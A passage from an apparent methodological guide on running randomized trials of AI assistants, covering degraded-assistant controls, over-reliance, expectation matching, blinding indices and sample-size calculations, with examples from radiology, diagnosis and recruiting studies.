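- They can introduce a systematic bias, so that the assistant is wrong in a consistent pattern. An assistant for analysts might overestimate costs for every small customer.
- They can lower its overall accuracy by substituting a weaker model, which makes mistakes of its own.
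- They can remove a feature, such as web search or follow-up questions, without making any answer false.

Inserting errors gives researchers the most control, because they know exactly which answers are wrong and can randomize which tasks contain them. Adding a systematic bias tests whether users notice a pattern. A weaker model's mistakes are more natural, but the model may also be slower or write differently. Removing a feature helps measure that feature's value, but it can't show whether people detect false advice.

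Researchers can also leave the assistant unchanged and choose tasks that it gets wrong. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a 2021 trial in which 22 physicians diagnosed 16 written cases. An AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses included the correct diagnosis for eight of the cases. The other eight cases may also have been harder for the physicians, so poor results on them would not prove that the list misled anyone. The trial allowed for this by having half of the physicians read the same cases without the list.

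*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. Language models learn mostly from text, and few people write about such details, so the model in the study got nearly all of the questions wrong. This method may not work for long. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question when the researchers tested them, but they were often right on the others.

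### How often, where and how plausibly the assistant is wrong

A low error rate is realistic but inefficient. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, a participant who does 20 tasks will see one mistake on average, so researchers need many participants to measure how people respond to mistakes. Most experiments use a much higher rate.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that were simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 (30%) were wrong.

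| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions therefore had a large effect even on very experienced radiologists. But the figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with unaided reading, so they don't separate the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice.

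Putting the correct suggestions first could make people trust the assistant more than if errors were scattered throughout. The evidence is mixed. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* reports a study in which the order of right and wrong suggestions did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones. But order can matter only if people find out which suggestions were wrong.

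*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how feedback on the correct answers affects an assistant's persuasiveness. Participants answered two-option reasoning questions, then discussed some of them with a language model instructed to argue for the right answer always, half of the time or never. The researchers measured the model's persuasiveness in the fifth conversation. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers conclude that the two models were equally persuasive.

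Researchers should give participants feedback only if real users would get it. A programmer who runs faulty code often learns about the error within seconds, while a doctor may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong.

The errors also have to be plausible and large enough to matter. A ridiculous error mostly tests whether people are paying attention, and a trivial one may not change anybody's score. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Researchers can estimate how hard the errors are to detect by showing them to a few people outside the trial.

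An expert may easily spot an error that a beginner misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Some markings pointed to harmless features that resemble an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false markings. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. With so few readers at each level of experience, one unusual reader could have changed these figures considerably.

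### Whether to warn people about errors

Warning participants makes a trial more honest, but it may also change the behavior the researchers want to observe. General warnings don't always stop people from following wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after the researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

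More specific warnings seem to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with training in AI diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

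The ratings came from three other language models, so the traffic light gave physicians a second opinion as well as a warning. The trial can't show whether telling physicians the chatbot's average accuracy would have been enough. But it shows that the harm from planted errors depends on how the assistant presents its advice, so researchers should report how the advice was presented along with the error rate.

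### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The table shows both for 100 pieces of advice given to the invented company's analysts on questions with two possible answers.

| | Analysts accept it | Analysts reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice (70) | 56 | 14 (under-reliance) |
| Wrong advice (30) | 18 (over-reliance) | 12 |

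The analysts accept 18 of the 30 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 60%, and reject 14 of the 70 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 20%. They end up with 68 correct answers, counting the 56 right answers they accept and the 12 wrong ones they reject.

Researchers sometimes report only how often people follow the assistant, which is 74% here. That rate doesn't measure how well people use the advice. If the analysts had accepted 74% of both the right and the wrong advice, they would have got only about 60 answers right.

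Some doctors who agree with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counted a response as automation bias, or undue deference to a machine, if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion in a breast-imaging experiment. If 25% of unaided doctors make a particular mistake and 60% of doctors given wrong advice make it, the advice accounts for only 35 of those 60 percentage points.

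To find the unaided rate, researchers need either a group without the assistant or each person's answer before they see the advice. Asking for answers first requires fewer participants, but it may make people more reluctant to change their minds than they would be in ordinary use.

A doctor who rejects every recommendation from an AI does not over-rely on it, but the AI is of no use to her. Low over-reliance therefore does not show that an assistant is useful. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that research on AI in medicine should move beyond trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, because evaluations often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians.

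### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the best-known experiment on lower accuracy, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to decide which of 44 applicants for a software job were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so every decision had a right answer.

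Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to four conditions: perfect recommendations, an algorithm that was about 85% accurate, one that was about 75% accurate, and no AI. Software engineers had written the two imperfect algorithms for an earlier experiment, so the algorithms' mistakes arose naturally. Dell'Acqua told recruiters how accurate their tool was and paid bonuses of up to $20 for correct decisions. Recruiters practiced on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and the main results cover the other 32. The figures for recruiters below combine the published control-group average with the published effects.

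| Tool | Tool's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker algorithm | 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Stronger algorithm | 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect recommendations | 100% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

The stronger algorithm was 15 points less accurate than the perfect tool, and recruiters using it were 10.4 points less accurate, so about 70% of the loss carried over to their decisions. The weaker algorithm was another 10 points less accurate, but recruiters using it were no less accurate than those using the stronger one. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people stop checking a good tool. Recruiters followed the stronger algorithm 74% of the time and the weaker one 53%, and they spent much longer on each application with the weaker one.

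The evidence that worse AI led to better decisions is not strong. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The weaker algorithm had a clearer advantage on a 10-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence in their decisions, but that result was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a stronger version of the claim from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with no AI. The published results don't show this. Recruiters with the stronger algorithm were 2.1 points more accurate than those without AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. But they were about 10 points less accurate than the algorithm would have been by itself.

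Because each decision had only two options, the published averages also imply rates of reliance. With the stronger algorithm, recruiters accepted about 48% of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 22% of the right ones. With the weaker algorithm, they accepted about 5% of the wrong ones and rejected about 31% of the right ones. The 5% is suspiciously low, because recruiters without AI were wrong 28% of the time, so even those who ignored the algorithm should have made some of the same mistakes by chance. The rates are reasonable evidence that recruiters over-relied more on the stronger algorithm, but the exact figures are not reliable.

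### Why a degraded assistant is not a placebo

Unlike a placebo, which is supposed to do nothing, a degraded assistant can do harm by giving wrong advice. In the example with six conditions, 70% of analysts succeed with the new model, 35% with the degraded assistant and 40% with no tool. The new model's 35-point lead over the degraded assistant therefore includes 5 points of harm from the added errors, and its benefit over no tool is 30 points.

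Researchers also control the size of the gap, because they choose the degraded assistant's error rate. Suppose that 80% of analysts succeed when their advice is right and 10% succeed when it is wrong, and that the new model's advice is wrong for one analyst in seven, which gives the 70% success rate. The table compares the new model with assistants that are wrong more often.

| Share of degraded assistant's advice that is wrong | Analysts who succeed with it | Apparent gain with the new model |
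|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59% | 11 points |
| 57% | 40% | 30 points |
| 64% | 35% | 35 points |
| 100% | 10% | 60 points |

The apparent gain equals the real benefit only when the degraded assistant is wrong 57% of the time, because its users then do exactly as well as people with no tool. With a lower error rate, the comparison understates the benefit because the degraded assistant still helps. Researchers can't know the break-even rate in advance, and it would differ for other people or tasks.

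A real trial shows how large the overstatement can be. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) asked clinicians to diagnose patients from written descriptions. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the clinicians worked at hospitals in 13 American states and saw nine descriptions each. The researchers gave them predictions from a standard AI model for some patients and from a systematically biased one for others, and also measured their accuracy without AI.

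*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that the standard model, with explanations of its predictions, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over this baseline. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. Without the baseline, readers would have seen only the gap of about 16 points between the two models, which overstates the benefit of the standard model more than threefold.

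The harm can be even greater when the assistant is nearly always wrong. In an experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues with 812 people, 28% of answers to the film questions were correct without AI and 10% with it. Average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it. Participants could decline to answer any question, and did so for 17% of questions without AI and 1% with it. The assistant therefore led people to give wrong answers to questions they might otherwise have left blank.

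When the researchers paid 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, people asked for advice slightly less often. Accuracy rose to 17% with AI and 33% without it, so the harm to accuracy was a little smaller but still large.

### What a no-tool group adds

The remedy is to include a third group that works without an assistant. Researchers can then report the benefit of the intact assistant separately from the harm of the degraded one, as Jabbour and colleagues did. They can also have each participant do some tasks unaided, as in the aneurysm study, provided participants don't remember a case from one reading to the next.

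A trial of physicians in Pakistan illustrates the limits of a design without such a group. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

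The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

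The trial is good evidence that planted errors can mislead even physicians with AI training. But both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial didn't test whether physicians did worse with the flawed version than they would have done alone. The flawed advice helped overall if they would have scored 65% without ChatGPT, but did harm if they would have scored 80%.

A reader might take the missing figure from *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of language model access among 60 physicians. This indirect comparison would be less reliable than a third group in the same trial.

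### Real assistants also make mistakes

One could defend the degraded assistant as realistic, because every real assistant is sometimes wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

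But the new model's 70% success rate already includes the effect of its own mistakes. Adding errors to the control group's assistant makes a trial more realistic only if the result resembles a tool that people might otherwise use, which an assistant that is always wrong does not. Dell'Acqua's weaker algorithm is a realistic alternative because it combined two algorithms that had performed about average among those the engineers wrote. Comparing it with his stronger algorithm is therefore relevant to an employer choosing between tools.

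Planted errors are more useful for studying what happens when a real assistant makes a rare mistake. Researchers can measure people's accuracy with right and wrong advice at a high error rate, then combine the two in realistic proportions:

expected accuracy = (1 − error rate) × accuracy with right advice + error rate × accuracy with wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced radiologists would have an expected accuracy of about 62% if the assistant's error rate were 30%, and about 77% if it were 5%.

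This calculation assumes that people treat the advice the same way at both error rates. They may well check less when errors are rare, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters apparently did with the stronger algorithm. Accuracy with wrong advice would then be lower than in the experiment, and 77% would be too high. Testing two or three error rates in the same trial would show how much people's trust changes with the error rate.

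### Planting errors without harming other people

A doctor can consent to receiving bad advice in a trial, but this doesn't mean their patients have consented to being treated on the basis of it. *Black Box Warning* also cites research in which erroneous alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors. Researchers should therefore not plant errors where participants' decisions affect real patients, customers or job applicants.

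The main safeguard is to use tasks without real consequences. The patients in Qazi and colleagues' study were fictitious, and the recruiters' decisions in Dell'Acqua's study did not affect anyone's chance of a job. A trial of programmers could use a copy of a company's software that is not connected to live systems, and the researchers could delete the code afterwards. Researchers who instead choose tasks that an unaltered assistant gets wrong are still responsible if they knowingly let someone act on the wrong advice.

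Participants also need protection. Jones and colleagues told them in the consent form that some deception was necessary and promised a full explanation at the end. In a trial with planted errors, the explanation should identify and correct each error, because a physician might otherwise remember a false rule and apply it to a patient months later.

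## Matching and measuring what participants expect

Noy and Zhang's control group had a typesetting editor but no reason to think it would improve their writing. *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (Boot, Simons and colleagues, 2013) argues that an active control rules out expectation effects only if both groups expect the same improvement, and that almost no trials of psychological interventions meet this condition.

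The treatment and control groups need to have matching expectations for each outcome. The University of Illinois' *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies* gives the example of people who spend weeks on memory training. They may expect better scores on memory tests, while a control group that does crossword puzzles for the same number of hours probably won't. Similarly, analysts with a search engine may expect to find facts as well as analysts with a chatbot, but to take longer to write a report. Web search could then be an adequate control for accuracy but a poor one for speed.

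Boot and colleagues used research on video games to illustrate the problem. In several experiments, people who practiced a fast action game improved more on tests of attention and perception than people who practiced a slower game. Boot's team ran two surveys of 200 people each, none of whom did any training. Respondents watched a short video of either the action game *Unreal Tournament* or a typical control game, *Tetris* or *The Sims*. They then saw descriptions and videos of the tests and said whether playing the game would improve their scores. Those who saw the action game were more likely to expect improvement on exactly the tests where the published experiments had found a larger gain from action games.

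### Unequal expectations are not proof of bias

The survey shows that expectations could explain the published gains, but not that they do. Expected and actual gains would also match if the games worked and people could predict their effects well. Anyone watching a shooting game can see that it demands quick attention to the whole screen. Simons concluded only that claims about the treatment are premature until researchers eliminate the difference in expectations.

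For expectations to bias a trial, the groups must expect different things, and those expectations must change the outcome. Boot and colleagues' survey tested only the first condition. The evidence on the second is mixed. *No Effect of Expectancy on Visuospatial Attention in Brief Cognitive Training with Action Video Games* (Gonçalves, Tiraboschi and colleagues, 2026) cites eight studies with evidence of expectation effects in cognitive training and six without.

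In one of the eight, Tiraboschi and others (2019) told some participants that video games have cognitive benefits, then had everyone play Sudoku. Those told of the benefits improved more on a test of spotting a target among distractors, but not on a second attention test. In 2025, Joessel and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people and better concealment and found no effect of either positive or negative expectations.

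Gonçalves and colleagues then tried a 90-second video about the benefits of action games, followed by about ten minutes of a virtual-reality shooter. Among the 77 of 140 participants who took the attention test both before and after playing, the video raised expectations but not scores. The other 63 took only the final test. The video did not raise their expectations, so their scores provide little evidence about whether expectations matter. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but its failure to confirm Tiraboschi's earlier result is notable because he helped run it.

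In the placebo studies of imaginary AI, too, belief changed people's ratings of their performance more clearly than their scores. Unequal expectations could still affect scores if people with low expectations give up sooner.

Evidence that expectations do match can strengthen a result. *Is the Effect of Aerobic Exercise on Cognition a Placebo Effect?* (Stothart, Simons and colleagues, 2014) used the same survey method for trials in which older adults who walked regularly improved more on mental tests than those who did stretching and toning. The 171 respondents in the analysis expected about as much improvement from stretching as from walking, and on some measures slightly more, so expectations probably don't explain the walkers' advantage. But the researchers excluded people who already knew of research linking exercise to better thinking, and a real trial would probably include some of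 them.

### How closely each comparator can match expectations

An earlier model with its name hidden should match expectations best, at least until participants notice differences in speed, style or quality. A degraded assistant matches them equally well at first, but obvious errors will quickly lower participants' opinion of it.

A sham assistant comes second because users can soon tell from a chatbot's answers that it is a sham. The order could be reversed for a tool that users have little chance to test, such as the sham polyp detector.

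Web search comes third. Participants expect a search engine to be useful, but they recognize it and may have volunteered hoping to try something newer. Expectations can match more closely if researchers conceal the technology, as Spatharioti and colleagues did.

Participants given no tool have the least reason to expect improvement, and they know which group they are in. *A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy* reports a small trial comparing a real treatment, an imitation treatment and usual care. All 10 people in usual care correctly identified their group. Of the 11 who got the imitation, only 1 did, and 6 thought they had the real treatment.

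This ranking matters to researchers who want to measure how much the model itself helps, but much less to a company deciding whether to buy a chatbot.

### Making expectations more alike

Researchers should measure expectations in a pilot, with people who won't take part in the trial. Each person sees a description and a short demonstration of one tool, then an example of each outcome measure, and estimates how much the tool would change their result on it. The pilot can also help researchers choose between controls. *Perceptions of Brain Training* suggests using public ratings to decide, for instance, whether crossword puzzles or action video games are the better control for brain-training games.

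A small pilot can't establish that expectations are equal. If about half of the respondents expect a benefit and 200 people rate each tool, the 95% confidence interval for the difference will extend about 10 percentage points either way. Stothart and colleagues caution that their respondents knew about only one exercise program, whereas participants in a real trial may know what the other group is getting. Researchers can test whether this knowledge changes expectations by telling half of the pilot sample about both tools.

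The next step is to describe both conditions in equally favorable terms. Telling one group that it will "work with advanced AI" and the other that it is "the control group" would undo much of the benefit of a good comparator. Researchers could instead tell everybody that the study compares two ways of solving data problems. Boot suggests misleading the control group into expecting the larger improvement. If the treatment group still did better, expectations would be unlikely to explain it. This requires the same safeguards as other deception, and it may not work. Participants in Kloft and colleagues' study still expected a lot from an imaginary AI after reading that it would make them perform worse.

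Both groups should also get training of the same length and quality, from the same staff. The search arm's training could cover choosing search terms and comparing sources. Giving both groups AI training, as Active Site did, equalizes the instruction but not necessarily what participants expect.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, is the source of the placeholder interface mentioned at the start. It recommends that researchers switch off the AI features, match the two versions on how much information people can reach and how complicated the screen is to use, and test both in a pilot. Researchers should also avoid giving the AI group a better interface along with the AI.

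Giving each arm a matching screen does not guarantee that participants will have the same expectations. For example, a gray "Ask AI" button that never works would keep reminding control participants of what they lack. Something usable in the same space would probably be better, such as a search box in a search arm or a notepad in a no-tool control.

### Asking participants which group they are in

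Even careful matching may fail, so researchers should measure participants' beliefs during the trial. They can ask participants which tool they think they have and how much they expect it to improve each outcome. The first question is useful only when participants could mistake one group's tool for another's. Participants in a search arm or a no-tool control know what they have, so only the second question is informative there.

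Bang's blinding index summarizes the guesses within one group:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all participants in the group

People who answer "don't know" count only in the denominator. The index is 1 if everybody guesses correctly, 0 if right and wrong guesses are equal in number, and −1 if everybody guesses wrong. Suppose 100 analysts have the new model, and 45 guess correctly, 35 guess wrong and 20 answer "don't know". The index is (45 − 35) ÷ 100 = 0.10. We would expect the same numbers if 10 people knew which model they had, 20 were unsure, and the other 70 guessed at random.

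The standard error is √[(share right + share wrong − index²) ÷ number of people], which is 0.089 here, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.27. This is consistent with random guessing but also with a fairly large minority knowing their group. Cut-offs for successful blinding vary. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, counts values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing, while *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a chiropractic trial, gives 0.30 as the usual upper limit. Reporting the index with its interval is better than declaring that blinding succeeded or failed.

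Researchers need the index for both groups, because matching beliefs can produce very different values:

| What participants believe | Index, new model | Index, earlier model | Do beliefs match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups guess at random | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Nearly everybody thinks they have the new model | Near 1 | Near −1 | Yes |
| Nearly everybody guesses correctly | Near 1 | Near 1 | No |

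An index near 1 in the new-model group therefore doesn't by itself show a problem. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* proposes a more direct measure, which is the difference between the groups in the share who think they have the new model, among those who make a guess. This difference is 0 in the first row, close to 0 in the second and close to 1 in the third.

Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, applied Bang's index to two trials of a minor procedure on the lining of the womb, which doctors hoped would help women conceive. The control group had a sham procedure that hurt much less. The index was 0.51 in the treatment group and 0.23 in the sham group. Among the women who made a guess, 83% of the treatment group and 36% of the sham group thought they had had the real procedure. (These figures come from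 the table of guesses, because the overall percentages in the abstract add up to 109%.)

The women's beliefs did not appear to affect how closely they followed the trial's rules or when they tried to conceive, although the researchers relied largely on self-reports. Lensen and colleagues say that CONSORT dropped its recommendation to report checks of participants' guesses because the effect of those guesses on behavior matters more than the guesses themselves. That is a good reason to also measure effort and time, but not to stop asking about beliefs.

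### Why a late guess can mislead

Participants who do well may conclude that they had the better tool. In Lensen and colleagues' trials, the procedure had no detectable effect on pregnancy. Among women who made their first guess at the end, all nine who had conceived in the treatment group thought they had received the real procedure. In the sham group, five of the eight who had conceived thought so too, compared with 24% of those who had not conceived.

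The company's trial of the new model against the earlier one, with success rates of 70% and 62%, shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that nobody can tell the models apart, but everybody who solves the problem guesses "new" and everybody who fails guesses "earlier". In the new-model group, 70% will guess correctly and 30% wrongly, so the index will be 0.40. In the earlier-model group, 38% will guess correctly and 62% wrongly, so it will be −0.24. The index for the new-model group is above both cut-offs, although participants had no clue except their own results.

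A late guess can also make blinding look better than it was. In Lensen and colleagues' treatment group, where most women did not conceive, the blinding index was 0.60 for early guesses and 0.41 for late ones. That difference may be due to chance, but people working on very hard problems could similarly decide that they must have the weaker model.

Researchers should therefore record expectations before random assignment, ask participants to guess which tool they have after a short practice task that both tools handle well, and repeat both questions midway and at the end. In Active Site's trial, beliefs moved in opposite directions over eight weeks, which a single survey would not have revealed. However, repeated questions may encourage people to investigate which tool they have. Lensen and colleagues limited this by randomly choosing who would guess early and who would guess only at the end.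 They also asked for reasons, which can help distinguish a flaw in the blinding ("It answered slowly") from a guess that may only reflect success ("I solved everything").

### The correct-guess-rate curve

If many participants guess correctly, researchers may want to estimate what would have happened with perfect blinding. Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023), in *The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'*, propose a method for doing this:

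1. Divide participants into four sets according to which treatment they had and which one they guessed.
2. Model the distribution of outcomes in each set.
3. Draw random values from these models so that half come from people who guessed correctly and half from people who guessed wrong.
4. Estimate the treatment effect in this artificial sample, and average the estimate over 100 repetitions.

Repeating the procedure with other proportions of correct guesses produces a curve that shows how much the estimated effect depends on participants knowing their group.

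Szigeti and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials of 230 patients in which the drug did nothing, 70% of patients correctly guessed their treatment, and patients' belief that they had received the drug improved their outcomes. An ordinary analysis found a statistically significant effect in 78% of these trials, and the adjusted analysis found one in 3%. When the drug had a true effect of 3 points, the ordinary estimate averaged 5.69 and the adjusted estimate averaged 3.04.

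They then reanalyzed a trial of microdosing, in which people take very small doses of psychedelics such as LSD. In that trial, 72% of guesses were correct. The ordinary analysis found significant benefits on five self-rated outcomes. After adjustment, only the gain in energy remained significant, and it shrank from 11.5 points to 6.8. The adjustment hardly changed the results on computerized tests of thinking, perhaps because participants did not rate those themselves.

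### Why adjustment does not restore randomization

Researchers randomize which treatment people receive, but not people's guesses about which one they got. People who guess correctly may be more observant, more experienced with AI or more successful at the task, so changing their share of the sample can make the treatment groups differ in those characteristics too. Szigeti and colleagues acknowledge that their resampled data are no longer randomized.

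The adjustment is most misleading when success determines the guess. In the company's trial, where everybody who succeeded guessed "new", 54% of all guesses would be correct, close to the 50% expected under perfect blinding. Resampling to reach exactly 50% gives success rates of 66.5% with the new model and 65.7% with the earlier one. This removes about nine tenths of a real 8-point gain, although there was no expectation effect to correct.

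Szigeti and colleagues warn about this and recommend asking people why they guessed as they did. In the microdosing trial, 55% relied mainly on physical sensations and 23% on mental benefits, which favors their interpretation. The distinction is harder to make with chatbots. A person who gets excellent answers may guess that she has the new model and try harder as a result, so the answers both help her and create an expectation.

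Other ways of adjusting for belief have similar problems. Two researchers reanalyzed an experiment on whether weak electrical stimulation of the brain makes people's minds wander, and concluded that participants' beliefs about the stimulation predicted the outcome better than the stimulation itself. *Intervention is a better predictor of tDCS mind-wandering effects than subjective beliefs* argues against this conclusion because the reanalysis pooled all the conditions, though only one kind of stimulation had produced a meaningful effect.

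Researchers can safely adjust for expectations measured before random assignment, which may make the estimate more precise. But those expectations are already similar in both groups on average, so the adjustment can't remove a difference that arises once people start using their tools. The unadjusted comparison should remain the main result, with the correct-guess-rate curve as a secondary check on how far that result might depend on belief. To measure the effect of belief itself, researchers have to randomize what they tell people, as in the two-by-two design with real and sham assistants.

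## Setting the sample size and analysing the result

A trial needs enough participants for the unadjusted comparison between groups to be informative, and a strong comparator can increase the required number more than tenfold.

### What a strong comparator costs

Researchers begin by choosing how often they are willing to be wrong in each direction. With a two-sided 5% test, a trial of two equally good tools has a 5% chance of declaring a difference anyway. With 80% power, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. For success rates, the general formula in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* then becomes:

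people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.842, the standard values for a 5% test and 80% power. In the invented company, 70% of analysts succeed with the new model and 55% with web search, so each group needs 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.15², or about 160 people. The table applies the formula to all five comparators. The last column uses the stricter 0.5% threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims.

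| Control condition | Gain with the new model | People per group, 5% test | People per group, 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded assistant | 35 points | 29 | 48 |
| No tool | 30 points | 40 | 67 |
| Sham assistant | 27 points | 49 | 84 |
| Web search | 15 points | 160 | 271 |
| Earlier model | 8 points | 547 | 927 |

*Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly different formula. At the 5% level, it requires 42 people for a comparison with no tool, 163 with search and 550 with the earlier model, so the choice of formula hardly changes the sample size. The choice of comparator has a much larger effect. Replacing the no-tool group with the earlier model makes the trial about 13 times as large, because halving a difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it.

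If the company has only 600 analysts, a trial of the new model against the earlier one will have 55% power. With 200 analysts, it will have 22%, and any significant gain it finds will be exaggerated, which statisticians call the winner's curse. This happens because the true gain is 8 points, but a difference between two groups of 100 has to reach about 13 points to be significant.

For outcomes such as grades, the number of people needed per group is 15.7 ÷ d², where d is the expected difference in standard deviations. The guidelines suggest planning for a d of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no better evidence, which means 99 to 175 people per group. That range of d is probably too optimistic for an earlier-model arm. In Merali's experiment with translators, a tenfold increase in training compute raised grades by only 0.18 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 485 people per group to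 detect that difference.

These are the numbers of people who must finish the trial. If 10% are expected to drop out, a trial that needs 160 people must recruit 178 (160 ÷ 0.9), although extra recruits don't correct the bias caused when different kinds of people leave each group. Contamination raises the required number further. Extra tasks can't replace extra people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If 20 people do 8 tasks each and the correlation between a person's answers is 0.3, their 160 answers carry about as much information as 52 independent ones (160 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.3)).

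### Tasks that nearly everybody fails or solves

The formula gives a reliable sample size only if researchers estimate the success rates accurately. A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that nearly everybody fails, and a ceiling effect when it is so easy that nearly everybody succeeds. Either can hide a real difference between tools. If 2% of analysts solve a problem with search and 4% with the new model, the trial needs about 1,140 people per group. It needs the same number if the rates are 96% and 98%.

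A pilot with the control condition can reveal such problems, but it gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. If 11 of 20 people succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%. Far fewer people finished Active Site's laboratory trial than its planners had assumed. Hong and colleagues later calculated that, with the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. They recommend larger pilots or longer trials.

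When few people will finish a task, measuring partial progress can provide more information. Suppose that 5% of a search group and 8% of an AI group finish a long task, while 40% and 55% get at least halfway. A trial would need about 1,060 people per group to detect the difference in finishing, but about 170 per group to detect the difference in reaching the halfway point.

Hong and colleagues registered a milestone for each task before the trial. More people in the AI group reached it on every task except virus production. But the milestones came late in each procedure, so they didn't distinguish people who had made a good start from people who had hardly begun. The researchers therefore also tracked smaller steps. They modelled this progress statistically by assuming that AI helps equally at every step of a task. That is doubtful for cloning, where more of the AI group completed every step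 except the last.

Partial progress is a different outcome from success. When the task is to make a working virus, AI that speeds up the reading and ordering at the start may not help with the difficult step at the end. Researchers should choose which intermediate steps to measure before the trial begins, and report the share of participants who finish the whole task alongside those results.

Another approach is to divide the task into segments and let everyone attempt each one, even if they failed the one before. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, partly because it shows where people fail. It also keeps the comparison fair. If only people who passed the first segment could try the second, the AI group at the second segment might include weaker people who passed the first only with AI's help.

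### When two groups tie

If a trial finds no difference between two assistants, both may be useful or both may be useless. Suppose that 41% of analysts succeed with a new assistant and 40% with an older one. Both assistants help a great deal if 25% would have succeeded with no tool, but hardly at all if 40% would have.

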